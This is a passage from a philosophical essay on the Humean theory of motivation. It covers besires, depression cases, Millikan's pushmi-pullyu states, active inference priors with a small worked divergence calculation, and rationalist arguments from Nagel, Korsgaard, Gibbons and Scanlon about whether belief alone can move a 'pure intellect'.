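Little, in *Virtue as knowledge* (1997), replied that the two directions of fit can attach to different contents, so no single perception has to both end the state and preserve it. The woman believes that her neighbour needs help, and she is disposed to get him help. Seeing that nobody has helped him yet gives her no evidence against his needing it, so her state persists as both belief and desire. If he then stands up and jogs down the stairs, she loses the belief and, with it, the impulse to take his arm.

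Christian Williams gives an example with less at stake. Joe believes that it would be nice if his house were purple, and this belief disposes him to go and buy paint. Seeing that his house is green gives him no evidence against the belief. But if a computer-generated picture showed him how ugly a purple house would be, he would stop believing it would be nice, and presumably he would not buy the paint. Williams expects Smith to answer that Joe's state combines a desire for a purple house with a belief that he has this desire. Smith may be right, but he would need a further argument, because Joe's state as Williams describes it involves no contradiction.

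Edwards tries to answer Smith with the example of an American football team, a single thing with two opposed tendencies. Its offence tends to score points, while its defence tends to prevent them. Anticipating the reply that these are different players, he adds that the offence alone does both, since by keeping the ball it also stops the other side from scoring. This doesn't meet Smith's objection, because scoring is compatible with stopping one's opponents from scoring. A real parallel would be a team that tended both to score and not to score. The offence does show that one thing can have two tendencies directed at different results, but that is the same point as Little's reply.

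### What kind of state a besire is

Edwards argues that besire theorists could mean several things, and that an objection to one version often doesn't apply to another. The judgement that I ought to give money to Oxfam, for example, might be fully a belief and fully a desire. It might instead be an unusual belief that can move people without a desire, or an unusual desire that represents how things are. Edwards also allows for a state that is neither a belief nor a desire, and suggests emotions as a candidate. According to Linda Zagzebski, someone who says "She is pitiful" expresses pity, which moves the speaker, and also makes a claim that is true or false.

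These versions have different consequences for a pure intellect. If the woman on the stairs has an unusual belief, a pure intellect could have the same belief and would help the neighbour without desiring anything. Both the Humean theory and the idea of an inert intellect would then be wrong. If her state is partly or wholly a desire, a pure intellect can't have it. Every action might still involve a desire, and the Humean's mistake would be to think that the desire must be separate from the belief. Pity is harder to classify, but someone who pities a sufferer usually wants the suffering to stop, so in the broad sense of "desire" a pure intellect probably couldn't feel pity either.

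Simon Blackburn objects that besires, states that are both belief and desire, would make it impossible to criticise people properly. Suppose some boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer. We want to say that they noticed his shyness perfectly well but responded to it badly. If noticing and responding are a single state, Blackburn argues, we can say only that the boys lacked the state a kinder boy would have had. Edwards replies by adding a teacher to the example, who asks the boys why they are teasing the newcomer. They tell her that he blushes, says little and looks down when people approach. She can accept all this and then discuss their attitude to it, because a besire has both a belief part and a desire part, and she can address either one.

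This answer has a problem, since the more easily the teacher can tell the parts apart, the more they look like two states. A besire theorist needs parts that we can distinguish but not separate. For instance, we can discuss a musical note's pitch or its loudness, but no note has one without the other. Moral judgement is like this only if nobody ever has the belief part without the desire part.

### When the judgement stays and the motive goes

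Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people often have the belief without the desire. Tiredness, despair, apathy or a sense of futility can take away someone's interest in doing good without changing her view of what is good. In such a state, Stocker wrote, "one sees all the good to be won or saved" and lacks the will to pursue it. Alfred Mele imagined a woman, Eve, who loses her husband and children and becomes severely depressed. She still recognises her duty to care for her sick uncle but has no motivation to do it.

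Smith turned cases like this into an argument against besires. If Eve can keep the judgement and lose the motive, then what seemed to be one state when she was well was really two. On Smith's view, it is enough that someone like Eve is possible. The argument also applies to Little's version of besires, because it works whether or not the judgement and the motive had the same content.

A follower of McDowell can reply that Eve has not kept the judgement. She still says that she ought to look after her uncle, but his need no longer strikes her as it once did, and her words now express an ordinary belief. That may be true of some depressed people. Stocker, however, describes someone who sees as much good as ever. If the only evidence that someone sees less good is that they are unmoved, no case could count against the theory. Hume's calm passions raised the same suspicion.

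Edwards prefers to say that a besire might be a belief that moves people on some occasions and not on others. He is answering Nick Zangwill, who thinks that the strength of people's motives varies too much for besires to explain. In Edwards's example, John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti on Tuesday and is strongly moved to give to Oxfam, but his phone battery is dead. On Wednesday he recalls his judgement and is only slightly moved. Zangwill would say that the judgement stayed the same while a separate desire weakened. In another paper, *The indifference argument* (2008), Zangwill maintains that his opponents gain nothing by calling the indifferent person irrational. John's case is consistent with Edwards's view, but Edwards has not explained what changed overnight. If John simply cared less on Wednesday, then his caring is the separate desire that Zangwill describes.

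*Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (Swartzer 2015) offers a reply that does more damage to the Humean. Swartzer spells out the rule behind Smith's inference: if a person can be in a state without being motivated, that state is never the ultimate source of her motivation. He then applies the rule to desires. Caitlin Davies, who described her depression in a television series in 2010, wanted to go outside and be with her friends. "It doesn't matter how much you want to, you can't," she said. Russell Goddard had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it to prepare for his son's wedding. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, and it broke his heart. *Depression and the Good* (2023), a post on the Blog of the APA, gives a similar first-person account. Its writer was paralysed in bed but "desperately wanted to get up", and is baffled by philosophers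 who assume that severely depressed people want nothing.

If these people had desires but no motivation, Smith's rule implies that desires are not the source of motivation either. A Humean might answer that Goddard was slightly motivated without noticing it. Mele would say that someone convinced he will fail to do something can only wish to do it, not desire to do it. A well-known experiment gives this suggestion some support. Dogs that had learned they could not escape electric shocks stopped trying, even when escape was possible, and some psychologists have taken this as a model of depression. But Swartzer points out that Eve too may have been slightly moved, or sure that she would fail, in which case her example does not show that her judgement had lost its power to move her. Yu, in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, suggests that depressed people keep their desires as dispositions,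 which the depression masks. A besire theorist can say the same about Eve's judgement.

Swartzer seems right that the rule counts against both kinds of state or neither. He also mentions psychological evidence that depressed people mainly lose the motivation to look after themselves and keep more of their moral motivation, so Eve may not be typical. Still, her case and Goddard's differ in a way that favours the Humean. Goddard's heartbreak is evidence, independent of anything he did, that he wanted to be at the wedding. Patients with clinical apathy often seem not to mind their own inaction, and if Eve likewise feels nothing similar about her uncle, it is hard to see what in her judgement still resembles a desire. Listlessness therefore makes it hard to maintain that everyone who recognises a duty is moved by it, though it doesn't show that besires are impossible.

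### Signals that both report and direct

Moral judgement may be a poor place to look for besires, since each side can redescribe the other's cases. Ruth Millikan found states with two directions of fit in much simpler creatures. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the form of the dance depends on where the nectar is. Another bee that follows the dance then flies there. On Millikan's account, the dance produces one inner state in the second bee, which both maps the location of the nectar and steers the bee towards it. In a 1995 paper she named such states "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. She thought it far too complicated to suppose that the bee believes there is nectar there, desires nectar, and infers that it should go.

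The two directions again apply to different contents. The bee's state is inaccurate if there is no nectar at the place, and it is unfulfilled if the bee never gets there. Millikan thought that many human perceptions also both inform us about our surroundings and guide what we do in them. A person who ducks when a ball comes at her head probably doesn't combine a belief about the ball with a desire to avoid injury.

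It doesn't follow that the woman on the stairs is in a state of this kind. The bee can do only one thing with what it has learned from the dance. A person who learns where the nectar is can go there, stay away because of the bees, or sell the information to a beekeeper. To use a fact in all these ways, a mind has to store it in a form that doesn't settle what to do. Millikan regarded purely descriptive and purely directive states as more advanced than the double ones. A thief might recognise the neighbour's helplessness as quickly as the woman did, and take his wallet. McDowell could again deny that the thief sees exactly what she sees. But the thief has to understand a good deal about the man's condition to exploit it, so a person can understand that much without wishing to help.

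Seen this way, a pure intellect would be a mind that had developed descriptive states and lost its directive ones. At the other extreme, a mind made up entirely of bee-like signals would act without combining a belief with a separate desire. It would still not be a pure intellect, because each of its signals would set a goal.

### Preferences written as predictions

Some neuroscientists doubt that the human brain ever separated belief from desire. They work within active inference, a theory developed largely by Karl Friston, in which the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. When the signals differ from the predictions, the brain can reduce the error by revising the predictions, which is perception, or by changing the world until the predictions come true, which is action. To pick up a mug, on this theory, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already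 holding it, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, describe the wish for a morning coffee in the same way. The brain predicts a future in which I am drinking coffee, and the gap between that future and my present condition drives me to make some.

Andy Clark defends this approach in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He treats desires as webs of prior "beliefs", some of which are positioned to bring about actions, and holds that a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. If that is correct, besires are not limited to virtuous people, and every motive is a kind of expectation.

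A small calculation shows how an expectation could do a desire's work. Suppose a system is in a cold place and can either stay or move. It predicts that it will be warm with probability 0.2 if it stays and 0.8 if it moves. It also has a prior, which in this setting is the probability of warmth that it expects before considering what it might do. The system scores each policy by how far the outcomes it predicts diverge from the prior, and it chooses the policy with the lowest score. If q is the probability of warmth under a policy and p is the prior probability of warmth, the score is

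q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as the two distributions become more different. With a prior of 0.9, staying scores 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), which is −0.30 + 1.66, or 1.36. Moving scores only 0.04, so the system moves. The results for three priors are as follows.

| Prior probability of warmth | Score for staying | Score for moving | What the system does |
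|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.04 | Moves |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.83 | Stays |
| 0.5 (flat) | 0.19 | 0.19 | Neither policy wins |

The system makes the same predictions in every row about what would happen if it stayed or moved. Only the prior differs, and the behaviour differs with it. A Humean would expect this pattern from two agents who agree about the facts but want different things.

### The dark room

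Critics of the theory ask why a brain that tries to reduce prediction error doesn't look for a dark, silent room and stay there, since its predictions of darkness and silence would always be right. Defenders reply that no animal starts with neutral expectations. An animal expects to be fed and to be at a certain temperature, so as it grows hungry in the dark room its errors increase, and it can remove them only by going out to eat. Kiverstein and colleagues borrow the term "first priors" for such expectations. A human body, for example, has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5°C, and according to the theory, it firmly expects to.

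The philosopher Colin Klein asked why a hungry creature wouldn't simply revise its prediction that it eats when it is hungry. The revision would reduce the error, though it would eventually kill the creature. The second row of the table shows the same thing on a small scale. If a system that has long lived in the cold adjusts its prior to its experience, the prior falls to 0.2, and staying in the cold then gets a perfect score. The system leaves only if it keeps expecting warmth at 0.9, however rarely it finds any. Wanja Wiese accepts that, on this view, adaptive action requires "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

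Clark responds to the challenge by appealing to precision, the weight the brain gives a prediction relative to incoming evidence. As Kiverstein and colleagues explain, he thinks evolution has given very high precision to the predictions that keep us alive, and that the brain shifts precision among other predictions as circumstances change. A prediction with enough weight resists the evidence, and the body acts to make it true.

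This explains why the animal leaves the room, but Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that it gives up the claim that one state is both a belief and a desire. Precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. While a prediction works as a desire, it cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. A single state can't represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. On this theory, the brain must therefore turn down its information about the hand while the hand is moving. Yet people keep track of a reaching movement and correct it if something disturbs it halfway. *Active inference and speech motor control* discusses a more general form of the same problem, which is that people can believe one outcome is the most likely and desire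 a different one.

Yon and colleagues also mention disorders in which people's motives don't match their expectations. Some people with addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel driven to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are the reverse of Eve's, because the urge persists without support from the person's beliefs. They are hard to describe with only one kind of state.

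### Whether a prior that ignores evidence is a belief

Klein developed the point with a case about learning. For thirst to make someone drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must withstand contrary evidence, or a few days without water would refute it. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to stop acting on the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need one for every other situation in which she ought not to drink, and the list would never end. A Humean can say much more simply that her beliefs about water respond to the evidence and that she now prefers a drink from a shop.

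Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), point out that the theory has changed since the dark room objection first appeared. In models that Friston and others have used since 2015, the system compares policies by their expected results, roughly as in the table. These models store beliefs about how the world works in one set of matrices and preferred outcomes in another. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but is surrounded entirely by blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that the preferred outcomes are desires, whatever the modellers call them, because these outcomes guide the choice of action and don't change when the agent learns about its environment.

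Noor Sajid and colleagues tried to make preferences follow the evidence by giving an agent a rule by which it learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. In their simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a man in an Italian village with one restaurant, who picks dishes at random and keeps a tally. By chance he has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. Without considering how anything tasted, he concludes that he is the sort of person who enjoys spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of his life.

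So a prior can change with the evidence, in which case it comes to assign high probability to whatever usually happens, or it can stay fixed despite the evidence and serve as a goal, which makes it a desire under another name. Both kinds of prior are probability distributions, but that doesn't make them the same kind of state, just as the shopper's list and the detective's list in Anscombe's story could contain the same words and still differ in function. In this literature "belief" is a technical term for any such distribution, and Junker and colleagues note that the term leaves the direction of fit open. This wide usage also has odd results. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, the reviewer has trouble accepting that bacteria have beliefs about how likely their preferred states are.

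Not everyone in the field accepts this conclusion. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a chain of inference that starts from a person's emotional state and ends with the precision of particular courses of action. Kiverstein and colleagues also think that emotion helps to set precision. They extend the first priors to cover habits and skills as well as bodily needs, partly because the need to keep bodily states such as temperature steady can't fully explain why people risk their lives for a thrill. This may be a good account of how human brains produce desires. But Kiverstein and colleagues understand affect as a "lack of indifference", and a mind that isn't indifferent is not a pure intellect. A Humean can accept their account of how something comes to matter to a creature.

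The flat prior in the table is the closest these models come to a mind without preferences. Staying and moving both score 0.19, so the system has no basis for choosing between them, but it is not quite indifferent. A third policy that gave warmth with probability 0.5 would score 0 and beat both, because under a flat prior, less predictable outcomes give lower scores. The full theory adds a term called expected ambiguity, which penalizes policies whose observations would reveal little about the state of the world. When the prior is flat, the two terms together favour whichever policy will teach the system most. Junker and colleagues describe an agent without preferred outcomes as doing whatever reduces its uncertainty.

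Such a system would leave the dark room. It might also leave the burning house, or walk further in, depending on where it could learn more. A Humean will say that its designers have given it a desire, since the scoring rule makes learning a goal. If the designers removed the rule as well, the system could still predict the results of staying and of moving, but it would have no way to rank them.

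## Whether a belief about reasons can move someone by itself

A mind that can predict the results of staying and of moving still needs some way to rank them. A preference would do this, and a belief about which option there is more reason to choose might too. Rationalists often complain that Humeans overlook such beliefs. *Moral Motivation* gives the example of a train to the airport. If you believe that the train is about to leave, you still don't know whether to board it, because that depends on whether you want to get to the airport or keep away from it. But if you believe that it would be good to go to the airport, you do seem to know what to do.

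Suppose Nora knows that a pill taken tonight will prevent severe pain tomorrow. She feels well now, the pill tastes bitter, and she has no urge to take it. But she thinks she ought to, and she swallows it. Most philosophers on both sides would say that in some sense Nora wanted to take the pill. They disagree about whether that desire helped move her to take it.

### A desire that follows from the action

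Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that it need not have. He divided desires into unmotivated ones, such as hunger, which simply come over us, and motivated ones, which we arrive at by deliberating. Nora's desire to take the pill is a motivated desire, since she has it only because of what she believes about tomorrow. A Humean will look for another desire behind it, the desire to be free of pain tomorrow. Nagel agrees that Nora has this desire, but he thinks that saying so adds nothing to the explanation. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

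1. Nora takes the pill because she believes it will prevent pain tomorrow.
2. It follows from this that she wants to avoid pain tomorrow.
3. So the second statement means no more than the first, and we need not suppose that the desire was one of the causes of her action.

Nagel calls the desire "only a logically necessary condition". Whatever explains why Nora pursues a painless day also explains why she wants one, and that explanation might not include another desire.

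Nagel cared about this because he thought imprudence and callousness were mistakes. If reasons came only from present desires, Nora might have no reason tonight to prepare for something she knows she will want tomorrow. She might even have a reason to do something tonight that she will have reason to undo in the morning. Nagel found this absurd, and he thought other people's interests give us reasons much as our own future interests do. Philippa Foot and John McDowell both built on his argument.

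Pigden thinks the third step is a plain mistake. If John is a son, it follows that he has or has had parents, but not that they played no part in producing him. Similarly, Nora's desire might follow from the description of what she did because acting on a belief already involves a desire that helps produce the action. This seems decisive against the argument as a proof that beliefs move people unaided. Pigden also considers a more modest reading, on which Nagel meant only that our concepts leave room for such a case. He thinks that is probably true, but our concepts also leave room for flying pigs, so it doesn't show that beliefs ever do move people unaided.

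He thinks it is true because a desire involves more than a push towards one action. If Nora wants a painless day, she will also be inclined to try another pharmacy when the bottle is empty, and to avoid anything that would stop the pill from working. We can conceive of someone who takes the pill to prevent pain but has none of these other inclinations, though Pigden says this would be psychologically weird. But Nora as a rationalist describes her would have the other inclinations too, since her judgement that she ought to avoid the pain would support all of them. So the inclinations are evidence that she has a desire, but they don't show whether the judgement produced it.

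Smith agrees with Nagel about where some desires come from. As *A treatise of humean nature* explains, Smith thinks that to believe an act desirable is to believe that you would want to do it if you were fully rational. A rational person who forms this belief acquires the desire because of it. Nora could therefore reason her way to wanting the pill without starting from any desire, but she would still need the resulting desire in order to act.

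Jonathan Dancy goes further than either of them. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he extended Nagel's treatment to all desires, so that citing a desire never identifies a separate cause of action, and only beliefs move people to act. Pigden complains that Dancy gave no explicit argument for this and relied on Nagel's passage instead. Dancy's later book, *Practical Reality* (2000), does more to make the view attractive. In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), Darwall says that Dancy starts from the observation that we generally want things for reasons. Nora can cite tomorrow's pain as a reason to take the pill, and adding that she wants to take it would not strengthen her case.

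Darwall thinks Dancy's disagreement with Smith over whether motivating reasons are considerations or states of mind is partly a dispute about words. But he agrees with Dancy on one substantial point, that taking something as a reason is different from having a goal and that Humeans pay too little attention to the difference.

Dancy also argues that if desiring to take the pill just is being moved to take it, then something other than the desire must move the person. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that a cause in the middle of a chain is still a cause. Nora's desire may therefore have moved her even if a belief produced it. This reply defends only the weaker of the two Humean claims.

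### What a rational person would do

Hume called reason "perfectly inert", but many philosophers have thought of it as the active part of the mind. In *The Activity of Reason*, Christine Korsgaard finds this idea in Aristotle and Kant. In an earlier paper, "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), she argued that Hume's doubts about reason's power to move us have no independent force. Russell sets out and criticises her argument in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*.

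Korsgaard distinguishes a doubt about content, that reason by itself may give no guidance about what to do, from a doubt about motivation, that reason may be unable to move anyone even if it does give guidance. She accepts that a reason for acting must be capable of moving people, but only in so far as they are rational. Suppose that reason does require Nora to care about tomorrow. If she is rational, the thought of tomorrow's pain will move her. If it doesn't, perhaps because she is enraged, grieving or ill, she still has the reason but is failing to respond to it. So a Humean can't show that there is no such reason by pointing to people it doesn't move. He would have to argue that reason doesn't require concern for one's future, which is a doubt about content.

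Bernard Williams argued that a reason can move someone only by connecting with something already in their "subjective motivational set". Korsgaard replies that the set may contain more than desires. Williams hasn't ruled out that every rational being's set includes a capacity to respond to what reason requires. She also compares acting with believing. A rational person who sees that an argument is sound believes its conclusion, and we don't look for a special psychological mechanism to explain that step.

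Russell objects that when a rational consideration fails to move someone, Korsgaard is willing to look for a cause, such as grief, but when it succeeds, she says only that the person is rational. He compares this to knowing that a flame failed to ignite something because the thing was damp, without yet knowing how flames make dry things burn. He also thinks her comparison with belief is weakest where she needs it, because acting involves setting a body in motion and believing does not. He notes that Kant himself regarded how pure reason could cause anything as a fundamental problem.

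Korsgaard seems right that people who are not moved by reasons are poor evidence about what reason requires. But we can learn little from her argument about what any particular mind will do, because she makes being moved part of being rational. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars who likes eating human brains and knows that it is wrong to eat his. If the mantis eats his brain anyway, we can say that she was not really rational, but we could not have predicted this from how well she reasons. A mind could be excellent at inference and still lack whatever makes a mind moved by its conclusions about reasons.

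In *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, Gibbons (2009) asks if the step from belief to action is reasonable, whether or not people ever take it. He considers Nagel's case of someone who prepares today for what she thinks she will want tomorrow. Smith had said that she has a normative reason to prepare but no motivating one. But for Smith, normative reasons are facts about what would be desirable, and people may not know those facts. A man who wants a Picasso has a normative reason to buy the dull painting in front of him if it happens to be one, but that fact alone doesn't make it reasonable for him to spend a fortune on it. The woman's belief about tomorrow does make it reasonable for her to prepare, so Gibbons thinks Smith was wrong to class it as a normative reason.

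He rests his argument instead on beliefs of the form "I ought to", and argues briefly that the step from such a belief to acting never depends on desire. The step from believing that it is raining to taking an umbrella is reasonable if you can accept the rule "If it's raining, take an umbrella", and you can accept the rule if you accept that you ought to take an umbrella when it rains. Whether you should accept that depends on what you want, such as to stay dry. For Nora's step, the rule is "If you ought to take the pill, take it", and the corresponding statement is "If you ought to take the pill, you ought to take the pill". That is a tautology, so Nora should accept it whatever she wants, and her step is as reasonable as a step can be.

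It is hard to find a faulty step in this argument, but it is suspicious that a tautology should have practical consequences. The step from the statement to the command is doubtful, because someone who wonders whether to do what she ought to do will readily accept the tautology and may still wonder whether to do it.

Gibbons concedes that the short argument doesn't explain why the step is reasonable, and he offers a second argument about commitment. Believing something commits you to its being true, and doing something on purpose commits you to its being reasonable, because you act on a reason and so endorse it. He thinks this holds even if you kick someone in the shins. Suppose Nora believes it would be unreasonable to leave the pill, but deliberately leaves it. She has then committed herself to a contradiction. She could remove the contradiction by taking the pill or by giving up the belief,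 but if her evidence requires her to believe that she ought to take the pill, only taking it is permissible.

Gibbons takes the Humean theory to be a claim about which steps are reasonable, and he thinks these arguments refute it. Sinhababu takes it to be a claim about which steps human beings can take. Both could be right, because it might be reasonable to go straight from "I ought to" to an intention even if nobody has ever done so without the help of a desire.

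### Signs of a quiet aversion

Nora's lack of any urge is the best evidence for the rationalists, and T. M. Scanlon's account of desire strengthens their case. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that to desire something "in the directed-attention sense" is to have one's attention keep returning to what counts in its favour. Nothing like that happens to Nora. She remembers the pill once, sees that there is good reason to take it, and takes it. Scanlon's own example is a person who has to tell a friend some unwelcome news and does so with no desire to. He accepts that some impulse to act is present whenever we act, but he thinks the motive comes from seeing something as a reason, even when we also have a desire.

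A Humean can reply that Nora has a calm desire, if there is some sign of it other than her taking the pill. Sinhababu looks for such signs in what desires do besides motivating action. Desires direct our attention to whatever we associate with their objects. They cause pleasure when we vividly picture getting what we want or when it becomes more likely, and displeasure in the opposite cases. Vivid images strengthen them. They are either positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, or aversions, which bring relief or anxiety.

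On this account, Nora has an aversion to tomorrow's pain. She can truthfully say she doesn't want the pill, because in ordinary speech "want" often refers only to positive desire. But she would probably feel anxious if she dropped her last pill down the sink, and she would feel relieved if she then found another in a drawer. These feelings would be evidence of an aversion even if she never got round to taking the second pill.

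Sinhababu explains the missing urge with an example. If someone offered his family $100 for him to jump out of a fourth-storey window, he would refuse without picturing the fall. His desire to live would decide the matter while staying calm. But if a billionaire offered to give $100 million to Doctors Without Borders if he jumped, he would have to consider it seriously. He would imagine hitting the ground, and his aversion would become violent. Nora never doubts that she will take the pill, so she doesn't imagine the pain that would follow if she didn't take it.

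He treats the unwelcome news similarly. The person has an aversion to leaving the friend in ignorance and another to making the friend unhappy. The second aversion explains why the conversation is so unpleasant. Scanlon would need a separate explanation, since it isn't obvious why seeing and acting on a reason should be unpleasant.

Scanlon's other objection is that people can exclude a consideration from deliberation without weighing it. Nora might regard the bitter taste as irrelevant, rather than judge that the pain outweighs it. In Scanlon's example, the head of a philosophy department sets his own interests aside when he makes official decisions. Sinhababu says that the man has an aversion to letting those interests decide and knows it will stop him from acting on them, so he doesn't weigh them, because people don't weigh things they know they can't have. Scanlon had foreseen this answer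 and objected that a desire about one's own motives is just another desire, with no authority over the others. Sinhababu replies that it needs only enough strength to control the decision, and that the man may believe it has authority without that belief motivating him.

The hardest case for the Desire-Out, Desire-In principle comes from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). Darwall imagines Roberta, who grew up sheltered in a small town. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from lung disease, earn low wages and face violence when they try to organise. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says that her awareness of the suffering gave her the desire to help, and that we need not suppose she already had a general desire to relieve suffering. If she had one, he asks, why had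 she never thought about how to satisfy it?

Sinhababu answers that Roberta already had the desire, but nothing had brought it to mind. In the same way, he strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but on most days he never thinks about it because he believes she is safe. He takes Roberta's shock as a sign of her desire, since people feel displeasure on learning that the world is further from what they want than they had thought. He also imagines Pinkerton, who sees the film and pictures the workers' situation just as vividly, but despises them and looks for a summer job helping the management to break the union.

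A rationalist can say that Roberta's belief that the workers were being wronged caused both her shock and her decision. Sinhababu replies that this theory is less simple. Everyone accepts that desires that reasoning did not create move us when we are hungry or thirsty. If the same sort of state can explain what Roberta does, we don't need a second source of motivation.

Simplicity carries some weight here, but the evidence is weaker than in the case of his mother, where he could point to many earlier occasions when he worried about her. Roberta shows no such sign until she sees the film. Her shock might instead come from the sort of tendency Pigden described, a readiness to acquire a desire when the occasion arises. Pinkerton's case doesn't settle the matter either, because he agrees with Roberta about the workers' circumstances but doesn't seem to believe that their suffering is a reason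 to help them. A better test would be someone who believed it was a reason to help and still felt nothing, much like Eve, the grieving woman who recognises a duty to her uncle but has no motivation to carry it out.

### A claim about human beings

Sinhababu defends the Humean theory only as a claim about the actions that human beings perform or are psychologically capable of. He doesn't think it is a necessary truth. The claim about humans is enough for his dispute with Scanlon and Darwall, who say that people sometimes act without an earlier desire. But he can't use it to say how every possible mind would behave.

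*A treatise of humean nature* describes an example of a mind that would not fit Hume's thesis. The Angels are born with no desires. Whenever an Angel comes to believe that an action would be right, the belief gives it a new motivation to perform that action. Before then, it feels no pleasure when it imagines right actions and no displeasure when it imagines wrong ones. Once it has the motivation, it also has the feelings that go with a desire.

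Sinhababu thinks the Angels' new states are desires because they have all the usual effects of desire, which seems more important than their odd origin. He also thinks the Angels had no earlier desire to do right, because they had no earlier feelings of pleasure or displeasure. This relies on his claim in the dissertation that a state with no such feelings attached isn't a desire. If a creature could want things without any link to pleasure, the Angels might have been born wanting to do right, and the example would no longer show that reasoning can produce a first desire.

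If the example works, a pure intellect could come to want things merely by forming beliefs. Sinhababu suggests how this might be true of some minds but not ours. The physical structure of a creature's brain determines how it can reason, so beings with different brains might be able to reason in ways that we can't, just as we can reason in ways that other animals can't. Korsgaard thinks that the Humean theory is roughly true of animals, and that moral judgement requires an ability they lack, to generate new motives by reasoning. Sinhababu denies that human beings have this ability. If he is right about us and she is right about what morality requires, other beings could be moral agents even though we are not. He finds this far-fetched and takes it as a reason to doubt her account of morality.

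His evidence for the theory comes mostly from ordinary experience of deliberation. When he wrote the dissertation in 2008, he had found very little rigorous data that could confirm or refute it.

### From the end to the means

Humeans usually assume that someone who wants an end will be moved to take the means. Nagel and Korsgaard think this needs explaining. Suppose Nora does have an aversion to tomorrow's pain. She has no interest in swallowing a bitter pill for its own sake, so how does her aversion to the pain move her to take the pill? Nagel asked the same question about a thirsty person who puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst doesn't by itself move anyone to do something so technical. Adding a belief about how the machine works doesn't explain how the belief and the thirst combine.

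A Humean might say that human psychology simply works this way, or that evolution has given us a standing desire to take the means to our ends. Korsgaard replies that we can imagine a being who works out the means to its ends but isn't moved to take them, or even one who is moved to do whatever it believes will frustrate its ends. Such beings would be irrational, and a description of how our psychology happens to work leaves this out. Rationalists conclude that practical reason moves us from ends to means. If they are right, reason already moves people when they are only satisfying their desires, and it becomes easier to believe that it can move them in other cases.

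Finlay denies that there is a gap between wanting an end and being motivated towards the means, which reason would have to fill. He and his opponents agree that to want something is to have some motivation towards it. If a man wants his children to be happy, he must be motivated towards making it the case that they are happy, since their happiness isn't something he can *do*. To believe that something is a means to an end is to believe that it would help make the end the case. So motivation towards the end is already motivation towards whatever one believes to be a means. The puzzle about the vending machine arises from how we describe the action. If you asked the thirsty man what he was doing, he would say he was getting a drink.

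Finlay thinks people can want something without acting on it, because the motivation may be only mental activity, such as looking for a way to get the thing or avoiding plans that would put it out of reach. He imagines a man called Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife and never does anything about it. On Finlay's view, Jason still has a desire because, when he considers a job abroad, he briefly counts the distance from her against it, though he is ashamed of doing so.

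On this view, Korsgaard's being, who knows the means and isn't moved at all, does not want the end. Korsgaard objects that Hume seems to judge what people want most by what they do, which would mean that nobody could ever irrationally fail to pursue an end. Sinhababu quotes this objection in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* and answers it by separating the lasting strength of a desire from the force it exerts at a given moment. Suppose Nora stays on the sofa watching television and leaves the pill in the kitchen. Her aversion to the pain may be much the stronger desire over time, but the programme is vivid and the pain is not. She acts on the momentary forces, but the lasting strengths determine what it would be rational to do, so she can fail by the standard of her own desires.

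Korsgaard's argument is stronger when it concerns choosing an end than when it concerns merely wanting one. As Wallace (2001) describes her view, choosing an end means accepting a principle, which commits a person to taking the necessary means. Finlay agrees that mere desire involves no such commitment. For example, someone who wants a soda but has only prized commemorative coins to pay for it can reasonably stay thirsty.

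Finlay's solution depends on his view that desire consists in motivation, and he admits that his explanation fails if that view is wrong. But even if Korsgaard won this argument, a Humean would lose less than she suggests. Reason would then carry motivation from an end to the means, but the person would still need an end to start from. The Desire-Out, Desire-In principle allows this, since Nora's aversion to pain is one of the starting points of her reasoning. A rationalist needs a different argument to show that reason can give someone a first end.

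### A pure intellect that believes it ought to act

Nora's pill is a poor test for a pure intellect, because such an intellect would not mind being in pain tomorrow and so might have no reason to prevent it. Suppose instead that the pill is for a patient in the next room, who will wake in agony without it. The intellect knows this, can reach the pill, and has come to believe that it ought to give the patient the pill.

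Nagel would expect the belief to be able to move the intellect. Once it had handed over the pill, we could say that it wanted to spare the patient, but this would not identify another cause. Dancy would agree, and Scanlon would add that the intellect need only see the patient's pain as a reason. Smith would expect a rational intellect to acquire a desire first. But in the method he describes, people test whether each desire fits into a more coherent set, and it is unclear how an intellect with no desires to make coherent could acquire one that way.

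Korsgaard would say that the intellect will hand over the pill insofar as it is rational, and that if it doesn't, something must be interfering. Russell would ask what in the intellect is supposed to move it to act.

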